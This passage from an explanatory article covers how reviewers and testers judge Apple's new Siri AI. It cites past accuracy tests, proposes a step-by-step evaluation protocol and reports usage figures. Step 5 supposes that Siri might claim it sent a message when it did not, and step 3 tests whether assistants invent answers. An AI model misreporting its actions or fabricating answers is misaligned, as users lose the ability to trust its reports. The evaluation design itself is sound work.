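Reviewers also learn what Siri can and can't do. Gizmodo's reviewer needed about two weeks, and Mayo called Siri competent at actions "as long as you know what actions it can perform". People who stop making requests that fail will see fewer failures even if the software stays the same, but new users don't yet know which requests to avoid.

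Reviewers' expectations also matter. In April, Christoffel argued that the reported features sounded worth the wait. After a month with the beta, Christoffel (2026) gave the new Siri a glowing review in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*. Viticci spent his first weeks trying to replace Codex, a much more powerful agent, with Siri, and later decided this was the wrong approach.

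In January 2025 the blogger Paul Kafasis asked the old Siri who had won each Super Bowl. It named the right team for 20 of the 58 games played, or 34%, and wrongly credited the Philadelphia Eagles with 33 wins, according to MacRumors' *Siri Gives Eagles 33 False Super Bowl Wins in Basic Knowledge Test* (2025). Anyone could repeat this test on Siri AI and compare the scores. But lmnt.me's *Siri Will Never Win the Super Bowl* argued in June that accuracy on one subject doesn't show how reliable Siri is on others.

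In 2018, the investment firm Loup Ventures asked four assistants 800 questions each. Google Assistant answered 85.5% correctly, Siri 78.5%, Amazon's Alexa 61.4% and Microsoft's Cortana 52.4%, according to MacRumors (2018). With that many questions, Google's seven-point lead over Siri is unlikely to be luck. Loup Ventures also reported that Siri had improved by 13 percentage points in the 15 months since an earlier round in April 2017.

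A similar test of Siri AI would be harder to run, because many of its answers depend on the user's own data. The testers could proceed like this:

1. Create a fictional person with several years of emails, messages, notes and appointments, so that they know the right answer to every question. Put the same data on several iPhones and, for comparison, on Android phones with Gemini.
2. Wait until every phone has finished indexing, and record the exact software version.
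3. Write several hundred requests in advance, in proportion to what people actually ask. Include some with no answer in the data, to see whether the assistant admits this or invents one.
4. Make each request several times, both typed and spoken by people with different accents. Viticci's trouble with the Phoebe Bridgers single shows why one attempt is not enough.
5. Have people who don't know which assistant gave an answer grade the written replies. For actions, check the result in the app, since Siri might say it has sent a message when it hasn't.
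6. Count wrong answers separately from refusals, and record how long each request takes.

The distinction in the last step matters because a traveler will look up a flight that Siri says it can't find, but may miss the plane if Siri gives the wrong departure time. Apple's published evaluations don't provide these figures either, since they mostly compare the company's new models with its old ones.

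### How many people use it?

Before the release, only about 17% of iPhone users in the United States used Siri every day, according to a July figure from the analyst Gene Munster in MacDailyNews' *Daily usage of Siri among iPhone owners is currently 17%* (2026). He expected that to change. The figure describes the old Siri, and no survey or usage figure for Siri AI appears to have come out by early December.

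Habit may slow any increase in Siri use. Snell (2026), in *David Pogue tests Siri AI*, agreed with Pogue that the new Siri worked, but he had trained himself so thoroughly not to use Siri that he struggled to remember to try it. Heer had the same problem after years of disappointment with the old Siri.

Future figures for Siri use could include people who never ask it a question, because Siri now shares the iPhone's search screen with Spotlight. For example, someone who swipes down and types "Maps" to open the app might count as a Siri user.
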